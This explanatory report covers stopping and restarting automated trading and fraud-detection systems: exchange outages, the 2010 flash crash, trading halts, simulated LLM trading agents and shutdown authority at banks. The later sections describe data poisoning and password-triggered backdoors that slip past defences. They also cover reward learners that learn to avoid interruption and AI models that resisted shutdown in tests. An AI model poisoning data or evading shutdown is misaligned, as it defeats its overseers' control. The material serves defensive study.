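An earlier incident at Knight shows that testing a backup has its own risks. In October 2011, the firm used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One desk mistakenly kept using the test data to generate prices when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that one system but didn't review its controls more widely.

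### The Tokyo Stock Exchange

The Tokyo Stock Exchange failed on 1 October 2020 after a memory fault at 7:04 a.m. disabled a storage device in arrowhead, its system for matching orders to buy and sell shares. A second device should have taken over within 30 seconds but did not. According to the exchange's *Report on the Cash Equity Trading System Failure on Oct. 1* (2020), the supplier's manual wrongly stated that the switch to the second device would work with the exchange's settings. The exchange had tested the switch with a simulated network failure, not a memory fault.

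At 8:36, the exchange announced that trading would not open at nine. It then found that it couldn't use its normal controls to halt the market, because they depended on the failed storage. It had several plans for halting trading but none for this case. At 8:54, staff instead gave the order to cut the network connection between arrowhead and the exchange's members.

Cutting the connection stopped new orders from arriving, but arrowhead kept matching the orders it already had. Notices of the resulting trades accumulated inside the system and never reached the members. These orders were executed at the exchange but unrecorded at the firm, which is the most dangerous state for a person taking over. A trading firm that cuts off a program from outside may face the reverse problem, because the program can keep producing orders and updating its records as if those orders were reaching the market.

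Staff switched to the second storage device by hand at 9:26, and all functions returned to normal, but the market stayed closed. The exchange decided it would have to restart arrowhead, which meant asking members to send their orders again, and only a limited number could do so. The exchange had never tested a restart or agreed rules for one with its members. It feared that prices would not be fair with so many orders missing, and that brokers would be unsure how to handle the orders their customers had already given them. At 11:45, it closed the market for the day. This was the first full-day suspension since the exchange went fully electronic in 1999, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Stock Exchange resumes trading a day after outage, market steady* (2020).

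The repair took less than two and a half hours from the first fault, but the unfinished orders kept the market shut until the next morning. The exchange settled their status by declaring that no valid trades had taken place in the main market. It had already sent out some price information, which Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Treatment of Trades for Today at arrowhead* (2020) told members to disregard. Members' existing orders did not carry over to the next day. Trades on a separate system for deals outside the main market remained valid if members had sent the orders by 8:56.

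A trading firm depends much more than an exchange on having accurate records when it stops, because it can't declare its own trades invalid in this way, as an exchange can with trades on its own market.

Tokyo Stock Exchange had been working under the slogan "Never Stop". Afterwards, it promised to treat recovery as equally important and planned a way to halt trading that did not rely on the storage devices. It also drew up restart rules with brokers, investors and suppliers. Under its *Trading resumption through a system reboot*, trades that the exchange has properly processed and reported to members normally stand. The restart cancels all open orders, and members must send them again unless they have agreed otherwise with the customer.

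Partly executed orders need extra care under these rules. Suppose a customer asks a broker to sell 10,000 shares, and 4,000 have been sold when the exchange's system fails. The restart cancels the order for the remaining 6,000. When the broker sends it again, the exchange's system treats it as a new order, although the customer gave only one instruction. The broker can link the two orders by using the number that the exchange gave the original, which becomes available again after the restart. If the broker doesn't resend the order for the 6,000, it has to cancel the customer's order and ask for a new one.

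Between July and October 2026, the FCA also consulted on changes to UK share markets, including guidance on how trading venues should handle outages, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

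## When many trading systems stop at the same time

A firm that stops its trading program may take a small loss to avoid a larger one. But if many firms stop at once, the market may have too few buyers left, and the price can fall far enough to make more firms stop.

### From one stop to many

The danger comes mainly from market makers. They can usually cancel their quotes to buy and sell without much risk to themselves, but everyone else loses the chance to trade with them. The damage can then spread:

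1. A large sale pushes the price down quickly.
2. The fall passes a preset limit at some market makers, and their systems cancel their quotes.
3. Fewer offers to buy remain, so the next sale moves the price further than the last one did.
4. The price passes the limits of more market makers. It also triggers investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.
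5. The new sales meet even fewer buyers, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle can also spread from one market to another. A firm that normally sells futures to protect itself when it buys shares may stop quoting shares once it can no longer trade futures safely.

Suppose a share costs £100. For each £1 the price falls, ten market makers will each buy 9,000 shares and slower investors will together buy 10,000. A sale of 150,000 shares then lowers the price by £1.50. If all ten market makers stop once the price has fallen by £1, the investors have to buy the remaining 50,000 shares alone, and the price falls by £6 in total.

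With shares valued at the final price, a market maker that stops at £99 while the other nine stay loses about £9,400, compared with £10,100 if it stays too. If all ten stop, each loses £49,500, but a firm that stayed alone would lose more, about £59,300. Each firm is therefore better off stopping whether the other nine stay or leave, yet all ten lose more when they all stop than when they all stay. If the price soon recovers, the market makers recover their losses, but anyone who sold at £94 does not.

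### 6 May 2010

Something like this happened in US markets during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then sold them rapidly to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume without adding many real buyers, and the program sold faster as volume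 rose. Offers to buy E-minis fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

The fall spread to individual shares at about 2:45. Many market makers had systems that paused automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff worried that the price data might be wrong, or that exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave their firms with only one trade of a planned pair. Testimony to the U.S. Senate called stopping "the rational thing" for such traders, who earn a fraction of a penny per share and depend on accurate data.

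Some market makers stayed but offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and others left completely. A few switched to manual trading, the fallback that Zetzsche and colleagues later suggested. Volume had risen nearly tenfold, so their traders could cover only some of their usual stocks. A fallback that would work when one firm's system breaks down on an ordinary day may therefore fail when the whole market is in trouble.

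Orders to sell at any price were then filled against placeholder quotes, which market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares of well-known companies sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 values.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's Stop Logic system detects when a run of stop-loss orders would cause trades at extreme prices, according to the Institute for Financial Markets. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The gap between offers to buy and offers to sell quickly returned to normal, according to CFTC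 staff figures reported by FIA, a futures industry body.

The pause differed from the firms' own stops because it applied to buyers and sellers alike. When a market maker withdraws, sellers can keep selling to the remaining buyers, and other traders don't know whether the market maker will be gone for a minute or for the rest of the day. When everyone has to pause, selling stops too, and traders can use the time to place new offers to buy.

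One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Prices might have turned anyway, because a sudden fall with no bad news behind it attracts bargain hunters. The pause also came when conditions were at their most extreme, so some improvement was likely afterwards. Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 3 p.m. without any market-wide halt. The big seller's exit doesn't explain the recovery in the futures price, though, because the mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

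Some individual shares kept falling after the pause, while the futures price was rising, because their market makers were still absent and stop-loss orders were still arriving.

A joint advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A long closure is risky too. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, argued that share markets might not have coped with the extra load if futures trading had been unavailable. CME has an interest in saying so, but its argument is reasonable, since investors who can't sell futures may sell shares instead.

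In June 2010, the SEC approved halts that apply to a share on every US exchange at once. Trading would stop for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If only one exchange halts a share, sellers can send their orders to another, where there may be even fewer buyers.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) uses Nasdaq order records to compare shares that were subject to pauses with shares that were not. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility rose afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause. Halting many traders at once therefore seems to give people time to reconsider, but they may be just as nervous when trading resumes.

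### Halts in simulated markets

A simulation can run the same crash with and without a halt. In the preprint *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested trading agents based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They first asked three models what to do with 300 shares in situations such as after a sharp fall or a worrying headline. They then created as many as 800 simple agents that traded according to the models' answers, and had them trade a single stock for a simulated hour.

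The share was worth $100 throughout. Other simulated traders bought when the price was below that and sold when it was above. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. In one test, the agents read a false report that the company was under investigation. In another, a large seller unconnected to the agents caused a crash about as deep as the one in 2010.

Wang and Saxena compared two ways of stopping the agents without waiting for the LLM. A freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually fast. A loss limit stopped any agent that had lost more than 3% of the value of a full position. The figures below show the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's answers.

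| | False headline | Outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without a stop | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents with the freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with the loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Stopping hundreds of agents together therefore made the market safer in these tests, which seems to contradict what happened in 2010. The results probably differ because the simulated agents that stopped were mostly selling, while the traders who bought at low prices stayed in the market. In 2010, many of the firms that stopped would otherwise have been buying.

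The simulation can't show what happens when market makers use their kill switches, because its agents don't quote prices. The model does represent a market thinning out under stress: each sale moves the price up to five times as far when prices are volatile. But this effect depends on volatility, not on how many firms have stopped.

Wang and Saxena also tested a version in which agents that reached the same 3% loss limit sold all their shares instead of holding them. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because each agent's sale pushed others past their limits. An off switch that automatically sells a firm's holdings might be prudent for a single firm, but it could set off the same cycle if many firms had one.

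The freeze also produced false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and agents based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. That may be tolerable for investors who trade occasionally. If market makers had the same freeze, the market could lose most of its quotes on a calm day.

The simulation also included the rules that have since replaced the 2010 halts for large US shares. Under these rules, a share's price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. After the false headline, trading never paused in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, which was slightly too gradual to trigger a pause because the average fell along with the price. In the other crash, trading paused about twice per run, and the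 price fell 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used a different simulated market, in which mistaken orders and stop-loss orders arrived for a fixed time. A price limit prevented large moves because traders could not place orders far from earlier prices. During a halt, nobody could place or cancel orders, but the period of mistaken orders kept running, so part of the error could be over before trading resumed. A halt would help less with a fault that lasts until someone repairs it, such as a program that has learned to sell at the wrong time.

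None of these studies isolates the effect of kill switches at individual firms in a market where other firms depend on their quotes. To isolate this effect, a simulation would need to include market makers with their own limits and vary how many of them stop and how soon they return.

### Whether AI makes firms stop together

Firms can stop trading at the same time without AI, as they did in the 2010 crash, long before LLM-based trading agents existed. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that AI could make this problem worse in two ways.

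Danielsson and Uthemann treat an AI system as something that pursues its objective as well as it can. If that objective is the firm's survival, the best choice under stress may be to hoard cash and stop trading, which makes the crisis worse for everyone else. A system can do this without being faulty. AI systems may also learn from and react to one another, as human traders do. They have few real crises to learn from, since a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43.

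Building advanced AI systems takes a lot of computing power, data and skilled people, which favours large suppliers. If most firms buy from the same few, their systems may react alike and make both booms and crashes bigger. A regulator that uses the same supplier may not see this weakness until a crisis has begun. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore advise authorities to run several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data.

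This argument is theoretical and does not establish how much more alike firms would become. Wang and Saxena's questions to the three models provide some evidence. When shown the false report of an investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. Their responses differed when they were shown only price movements. Luna did not trade at all. After a large fall, DeepSeek often sold if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought if it wasn't. Luna also usually held its shares after two well-known hoaxes that made the others sell, and in most of its answers it noted that the news needed confirmation.

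Using different models would therefore help against some triggers but not all. These results are for sales, however. Firms with different models could still stop at the same time, because their limits often depend on the same market price. A shared model mainly makes a large fall more likely to start.

A shared supplier creates a more direct risk. If the supplier withdraws a faulty model, every firm that relies on the model has to stop or use a fallback, whatever limits the firm has set. Staggering the withdrawal would give the market time to adjust, but would leave some firms using a model known to be faulty.

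### The Bank of England's work on trading agents

The Bank of England is studying how AI agents might behave together. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank rejected the committee's view that it was waiting to see what happened. Its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

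Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech that June, *Agents of change* (2026), that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Evidence suggested that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly. Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents sooner. By September, the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade, according to Wang and Saxena.

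The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, on *Project Logos*, in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Researchers will compare them with agents that follow simple rules, look for what makes their decisions similar and test ways to influence their behaviour, according to BIS's project summary (2026). Portfolio managers mostly decide what to own, so researchers may learn more about agents selling at the same time than about market makers withdrawing at the same time.

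Breeden said this research could also explore whether faulty AI models call for the market-wide kill switch mentioned earlier or something like a circuit breaker (an automatic trading halt). She did not propose a design.

If the switch stopped only AI systems, and those systems supplied most of the market's quotes, using it could remove the buyers, as the firms' own pauses did in 2010. Halting all trading would avoid this, and nobody would need to work out which orders came from an AI. But it would also stop investors who urgently needed to sell, and people would still have to decide when the faulty models were safe enough for trading to resume.

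### Staggered limits and common halts

Giving firms different limits can prevent them from all stopping together. In the earlier example, suppose five market makers stop after a 1% fall and the other five after 2%. The table gives the total price fall for the original sale and for a larger one.

| | Sale of 150,000 shares | Sale of 200,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| All ten stop at 1% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
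| Five stop at 1%, five at 2% | 1.9% | 6.5% |

Staggering the limits nearly solves the problem for the smaller sale, because the price never reaches the second limit, but it only makes the crash less severe for the larger one. Firms already choose limits based on their capital and appetite for risk, so some staggering exists without any rule. Limits were staggered in 2010 too, but prices moved far enough to pass many of them.

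With staggered limits, each firm with the 2% limit ends the smaller sale with about 17,200 shares, compared with 9,000 for a firm that stops at 1%, so every firm would prefer another to have the looser limit. It would be fairer for all ten firms to halve their purchases at 1% and stop at 2%. The price falls would be the same as with staggering, but each firm would end the smaller sale with about 13,100 shares. Some market makers reduced their offers in 2010 without leaving, so this is possible, though a firm close to its capital limit may be unable to do it.

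Staggering is suitable only for limits triggered by market conditions. A firm whose own program is faulty should stop it immediately, as Knight Capital should have done.

An exchange can halt trading even if no firms volunteer to stay. If it pauses trading when the price has fallen 1%, and all the market makers return afterwards, the smaller sale lowers the price by 1.5% in total. If none return, the price still falls 6%. The length of the pause should therefore depend on how quickly firms can return. Five seconds may be enough for a program that has paused itself to check its data. A firm that has used its kill switch must reconstruct its orders and positions before it returns, and its staff may still be doing this when a five-minute halt ends.

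## Stopping a system that learns, and starting it again

Once a trading firm has reconstructed its orders and positions and repaired the code, it can usually restart an ordinary program. A self-learning system needs a further check, because the fault may lie in what it has learned. If so, restarting the same version restores the same parameters, and the system will repeat its mistakes.

### A fault that survives a restart

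Suppose criminals want a bank's fraud model to overlook a certain kind of purchase, such as expensive phones bought at night for delivery to a new address. They open accounts, buy phones this way with their own money and never report a problem. The bank records the purchases as legitimate and trains its model on them. After two weeks the model gives such purchases low fraud scores, and the criminals start using stolen cards.

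Nobody has changed the code and every server is working normally, so an engineer has nothing to repair in the usual sense.

How long the fault lasts depends on how the system updates. If each nightly update starts from the previous day's parameters, traces of the false examples can remain indefinitely, though they may fade. If the bank retrains the model from scratch each night on the last 90 days of payments, a false example drops out after 90 days, but the model relearns it every night until then. Restoring an old version of such a model helps only until the next nightly retraining if the false examples are still in the data. Staff therefore have to freeze the learning when they restore the old version, and keep it frozen until they have cleaned the data.

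A system can also learn faults from honest errors in its data, such as a shop recording refunds in the wrong field. The Bundesbank warned that a neural network will reproduce unwarranted relationships in its data as well as sound ones, and that the model's opacity hides problems with data quality.

### Choosing the version to return to

Suppose the model updates every night, the false examples start on day 10, and investigators discover them on day 24. The last clean version is from day 9. Returning to it removes the effects of the false examples, but also discards what the model learned from genuine data over those 15 days.

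Staff won't know at first that the poisoning began on day 10. To estimate when it began, they can have each saved version score the fraudulent phone purchases. If the day 9 version gives them 0.91, the day 14 version 0.70 and the day 24 version 0.12, the poisoning had probably begun by day 14. It may have begun earlier, because the first few false examples may not have changed the scores. To find those examples, staff need records of when each example entered the data, which account it came from, and who or what labelled it as honest.

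Staff will usually be unsure when the poisoning began, so they have to decide how far back to go. Let *a* be the cost of giving up one more day of learning, and *B* the cost of restoring a version that is still poisoned. Giving up another day is worthwhile if the probability that the poisoning began on that day is greater than *a* / *B*. With invented costs of £2,000 and £100,000, the threshold is 2%, so the bank should go back well past the most likely date. The rule considers one day at a time, so staff should also look past an unsuspicious day if an earlier one is suspicious. The cost *a* rises as the version gets older, because fraud keeps changing.

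An old model may also work badly if conditions have changed since it was last used. If the bank changed its blocking threshold on day 17 to suit the newer model's scores, the day 9 model may block too many or too few payments until staff change the threshold back. When Knight Capital removed its new code, the fault spread to seven more servers because the old version was running under changed conditions.

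The saved version may be poisoned too. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes an attack in which a poisoned model enters the training process as a checkpoint, a saved state from which training continues. A bank can store its versions where the training software cannot overwrite them, and record a digital fingerprint of each file. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since the bank saved it, but the model may already have been poisoned by then.

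Detailed records also create a privacy risk, particularly if several banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' data (federated learning). *PDLRecover* (2025) describes two earlier ways of repairing such a model after an attack. In one, a central server stores the shared model and every participant's updates from each round of training, and uses them to estimate the updates needed to rebuild the model. The other stores only selected information and rolls the model back by a variable amount, which is faster and takes less memory. In both, the server keeps past updates from every participant, which could reveal something about their data.

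### Finding and removing the poison

In an experiment on insurance fraud in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut the share of frauds that a model caught from 88% to 47% and its overall accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. An insurer would probably notice this before long, since the model was misjudging a quarter of all claims.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) argues that real attackers will try to stay undetected, because a victim who notices may throw out the training data and end the attack. The paper tested models that predict a number, as a model of expected losses would. Its attacks did less damage to lower the risk of detection, and they got past existing defences. In some cases, the defence left the model performing worse than one with no protection, so a bank can't assume that filtering its data is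 harmless. A new defence called BayesClean did better against these attacks.

The amount of false data can be small. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* reports that attackers often manipulate as few as 0.1% of the images in a dataset. At a bank with a million payments a day, the same share would be 1,000 payments. At £100 each, these would tie up £100,000 a day of the criminals' own money, though the criminals could resell the phones. A narrower attack might need far fewer payments, because the model has few examples of phones bought at night.

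*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-poisoning attack that defenders cannot filter out even when they know exactly how the attacker placed the poison. The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. It can also plant behaviour that appears only when someone enters a password. The attack passes from one model to another through data the first model produces, so it doesn't carry over directly to a fraud model trained on payment records. But it shows that a model can pass every ordinary test and still have a hidden weakness. Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's internal workings and auditing it after training, as well as checking the data.

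If staff can identify the false examples, they may be able to remove their influence without going back to an old version. Unlearning by gradient ascent reverses the usual training process for the poisoned examples, adjusting the model's parameters so that it fits them worse. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested this on models that summarise text, with 5,000 to 30,000 training examples, of which 5% to 20% were poisoned. Unlearning achieved recovery rates of 83% to 87%, depending on the type of model, and preserved the quality of the summaries.

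A recovery rate of 87% is encouraging for a method that avoids full retraining, but it leaves some of the fault in place. A slightly biased summary may do little harm, but criminals who find a remaining gap in a fraud model will use it repeatedly.

For the bank in the example, the main repairs compare as follows.

| Repair | What the model keeps from days 10 to 24 | What the bank needs | Main weakness |
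|---|---|---|---|
| Return to day 9 | Nothing | A clean saved version | The model misses newer fraud |
| Return to day 9, then retrain on cleaned data | Honest examples | A clean version and good data records | Any false examples left in the data can restore the fault |
| Unlearn the false examples | Most of what it learned | A list of the false examples | Part of the fault may remain |
| Retrain from scratch on cleaned data | Honest examples | All the training data, and time | The bank needs a fallback for longer |

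The bank could do both by returning to the day 9 version immediately and using it while it prepares a retrained one. If it can't find a version it trusts, it has to rely on fixed rules or another fallback until the retrained one is ready.

### Payments with no known outcome

A bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, so the data for the next model depends on what the last one blocked.

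A period on fallback rules changes this data, because the rules block different payments. Take the bank from the earlier fraud example, with a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its fixed rules block 4,496 payments a day, of which 500 are frauds and 3,996 are honest. The bank can record these in two ways, and both mislead the next model:

- If it labels every blocked payment as fraud, the training data will contain 4,996 supposed frauds a day, including the 500 that got past the rules. Four in five of the labels will be wrong.
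- If it leaves the blocked payments out, the model will see 500 frauds among 995,504 payments. Fraud will look half as common as it is, and the kinds that the rules stop may be missing altogether. The new model may then approve those very payments.

Investigators can fill in some of the gaps by asking customers, but not everyone answers, and the answers are unreliable for scams.

The random sample mentioned earlier is a more reliable remedy. If the bank approved 1% of the payments that the rules would block, it would sample about 45 a day. About five would be frauds, costing £500. In training, the bank would count each sampled payment 100 times so that the sample represents all blocked payments. After 30 days, it would have about 1,350 outcomes and could estimate the share of fraud among blocked payments to within about two percentage points.

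The sample also spares about 40 honest customers a day from having a payment blocked. If each blocked payment costs the bank £20, this saves about £800 a day, which is more than the bank loses to the extra fraud. At £5, it saves only £200, so the sample costs the bank about £300 a day overall.

The bank should draw the sample by card rather than by payment. Otherwise, a criminal who retries a blocked payment 100 times will probably get it through. The bank would also have to leave out cards reported stolen and very large transfers, so the model would learn nothing about those from the sample.

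Outcomes also arrive late, because customers may take weeks to notice a fraud. If the bank retrains the model on all its data up to yesterday, many recent frauds will be labelled as honest payments. The bank can wait for complaints before using the newest data, but the model will then be slower to learn about new scams.

A trading firm has a similar problem. While its trading program is off, the firm can still record market prices and calculate what the program's orders would have earned at those prices. It can't observe whether anyone would have accepted the orders or how much the orders would have moved prices.

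### Bringing the model back in stages

The bank can first run the repaired model beside the fallback without acting on its scores, much as Monzo tests Stand-in. This takes little more than computing time. Staff can see how many payments the model would block and whether it would have caught the frauds that the rules approved. To check its decisions on payments that the rules blocked, they still need the random sample.

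The bank can then let the model decide payments for 1% of cards, 10%, and eventually all of them. At 1%, the model handles 10,000 payments a day, including about 10 frauds. If it still missed 80% of fraud, as the poisoned model did, it would let through about £800 of fraud a day, compared with £80,000 if it handled every payment.

A small fault takes longer to detect when the repaired model is restarted on only a few cards. Suppose it stops 70% of fraud, when a healthy model would stop 80%. After a week on 1% of cards, it will have missed about 21 frauds, compared with 14 for a healthy model. Staff who set a cutoff halfway between those numbers would reach the wrong conclusion about one time in six. After 30 days, the faulty model will have missed about 90 frauds and a healthy one about 60, and staff would rarely be wrong. On 10% of cards, the model would process as many frauds in three days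 as it would in 30 days on 1%. But if complaints take two weeks to arrive, a seriously faulty model will do ten times as much damage on 10% of cards as on 1% before anyone knows.

Reasonable conditions for moving to the next stage would include:

- Staff have removed the false examples, or all the data from the suspect period.
- The model gives high scores to the known frauds, and to variations on them that it has not seen before.
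- The model blocks about as many honest payments as it did before the attack.
- The fallback is still working and can take over again.

Learning should resume last. If the bank restarts the model and its nightly updates together and something goes wrong, staff won't know whether the cause is poisoned data the model learned from before the shutdown or the new data.

The Bundesbank noted that retraining a model that requires supervisory approval, such as one that calculates a bank's required capital, can be a material change that leads to supervisory action. Rolling back such a model could presumably count as a material change too, so it would make sense for the bank to discuss rollbacks with its supervisor before an emergency.

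### Learners that pursue a reward

Some programs can also learn from being shut down. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward, such as trading profit. If staff often stop it after a certain action, the program may learn to avoid that action even when it is the right one.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. By a simple calculation, working outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner still wants it to fetch boxes in dry weather.

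A trading program might learn the same kind of lesson if staff halted it whenever it sold heavily in a volatile market. Without being programmed to avoid the switch, it could learn to sell less in a crisis, or to split its sales into pieces too small to attract attention.

Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. Two well-known methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they update it as follows.

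| Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|
| Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)] | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] |
| max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best action available next | a′ is the action the program actually takes next |

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the current estimate is 10, r is 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. In the new situation, the best action is worth 10, but staff interrupt the program and make it stop, an action worth 2. Q-learning uses the 10, so its estimate stays at 10, while Sarsa uses the 2, so its estimate falls to 9.28. After enough interruptions, a Sarsa program may avoid the situations in which staff interrupt it.

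Orseau and Armstrong call a program safely interruptible if its own choices, despite interruptions during learning, approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains the property with a small change: updating its estimate with an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one that staff forced on it.

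These conditions are hard to meet in finance. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, but a program that has bankrupted its firm can't return to earlier situations. The proof also requires that interruptions sometimes fail, so that the program can keep exploring. In one version, the probability that an interruption works is 1 − c / log t after t steps. With c equal to 1, it is about 93% after a million steps. A smaller c raises the probability, but never to 100%. A firm needs a switch that works every time, so it may have to give up the mathematical guarantee.

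The result does not directly apply to most fraud models, because they are classifiers, which learn to sort labelled examples and don't choose actions to earn future rewards. However, Orseau and Armstrong note in a footnote that removing interrupted periods from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias, and banks have much the same problem with blocked payments. Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the switch outside the program.

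Orseau and Armstrong left open a problem that matters a great deal for trading. A program that staff warn of an interruption should accept it and also prepare its current tasks so that stopping does as little harm as possible. They thought achieving this might require a completely different solution. A trading program would have to deal with its open orders and positions, as in an orderly shutdown. A program can therefore be safely interruptible in their sense and still leave its firm with £3 million of unwanted shares.

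### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, has a rule specifically for high-risk systems that keep learning. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

The missing-outcome problem can produce this kind of loop. If a lending model wrongly refuses applicants from one town, the bank never sees them repay, so the next version of the model has no evidence to correct the mistake. Approving a random sample of applicants would help here too, but it costs more, because the bank can lose as much on one bad loan as on a hundred fraudulent card payments.

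Article 15 also says that, where appropriate, a high-risk system must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning, meaning attacks on its training data or on ready-made components used in training. "Resolve" suggests providers should be able to repair the damage, but the article does not mention saved versions or rollback.

Like the stop-button requirement, these duties will cover credit scoring but not fraud detection or securities trading. The 2026 amendments left this part of the Act largely unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows no new wording in Article 15. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates an existing rule for systems that also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Under that rule, a system that complies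 with the Cyber Resilience Act also meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them.

Article 43 could also affect how quickly a lender can restart its model. It requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment, so routine retraining can continue within those limits. An emergency rollback or an unlearning procedure might count as substantial if nobody had planned for it. The provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the assessment itself, so the delay may be short. Describing these repairs in the original documentation could avoid the delay.

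## Who may order a shutdown, and whether they would do it in time

In the phone fraud example, investigators discovered the poisoned model two weeks after the first false examples entered its data. If nobody knows who may order a shutdown at that point, the model will keep approving fraudulent purchases while staff look for a manager who can.

### A named person and a deputy

Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that a bank must decide in advance who can take a model offline, which conditions trigger that decision, and who explains the failure to the regulator. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, and they think few banks have settled all three for their riskiest systems. They prefer a named person to a committee, because shared authority "tends to stall when speed matters most".

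One person can't always be on duty, so a bank needs a deputy on every shift with the same authority to order a shutdown. PayPal's filter failed over a weekend, when many banks had nobody following up alerts. Buckley and colleagues explain that UK rules let senior managers delegate a responsibility if they take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and make sure that person does the job. A night-shift engineer could then stop a model without waking the senior manager, who would still answer for the decision.

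Stopping a system should usually take less authority than restarting it. A bank might let one person stop a fraud model but require two to restart it, since a hasty restart can repeat the fault. Systems that detect money laundering may need two people for both steps, because a dishonest employee could gain from switching them off.

In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI, but proposed no new rules. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear route for raising problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to have escalation triggers, fallback options and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems. The FCA also criticised firms that did not adapt their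 monitoring as their systems changed, which is a particular danger with systems that keep learning.

US regulators have left more to the banks. In April 2026, three of them revised their nonbinding guidance on model risk but excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-moving. Duffus and May note that regulators expect each bank to manage the excluded systems with its own risk controls, which would include deciding who may stop an agent.

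### Two ways to be wrong

The person in charge may stop a system that is working properly or leave a faulty one running. A shutdown trigger that makes one of these mistakes less common usually makes the other more common.

This trade-off is sharp for the invented bank in the fraud example. Its healthy model flags about 117 payments an hour, while the poisoned model flags about 92 because it misses most of the fraud. The bank could program the application to switch to fixed rules whenever the hourly count falls below a certain number. But the count also varies by chance, so a healthy model will sometimes flag unusually few payments in an hour.

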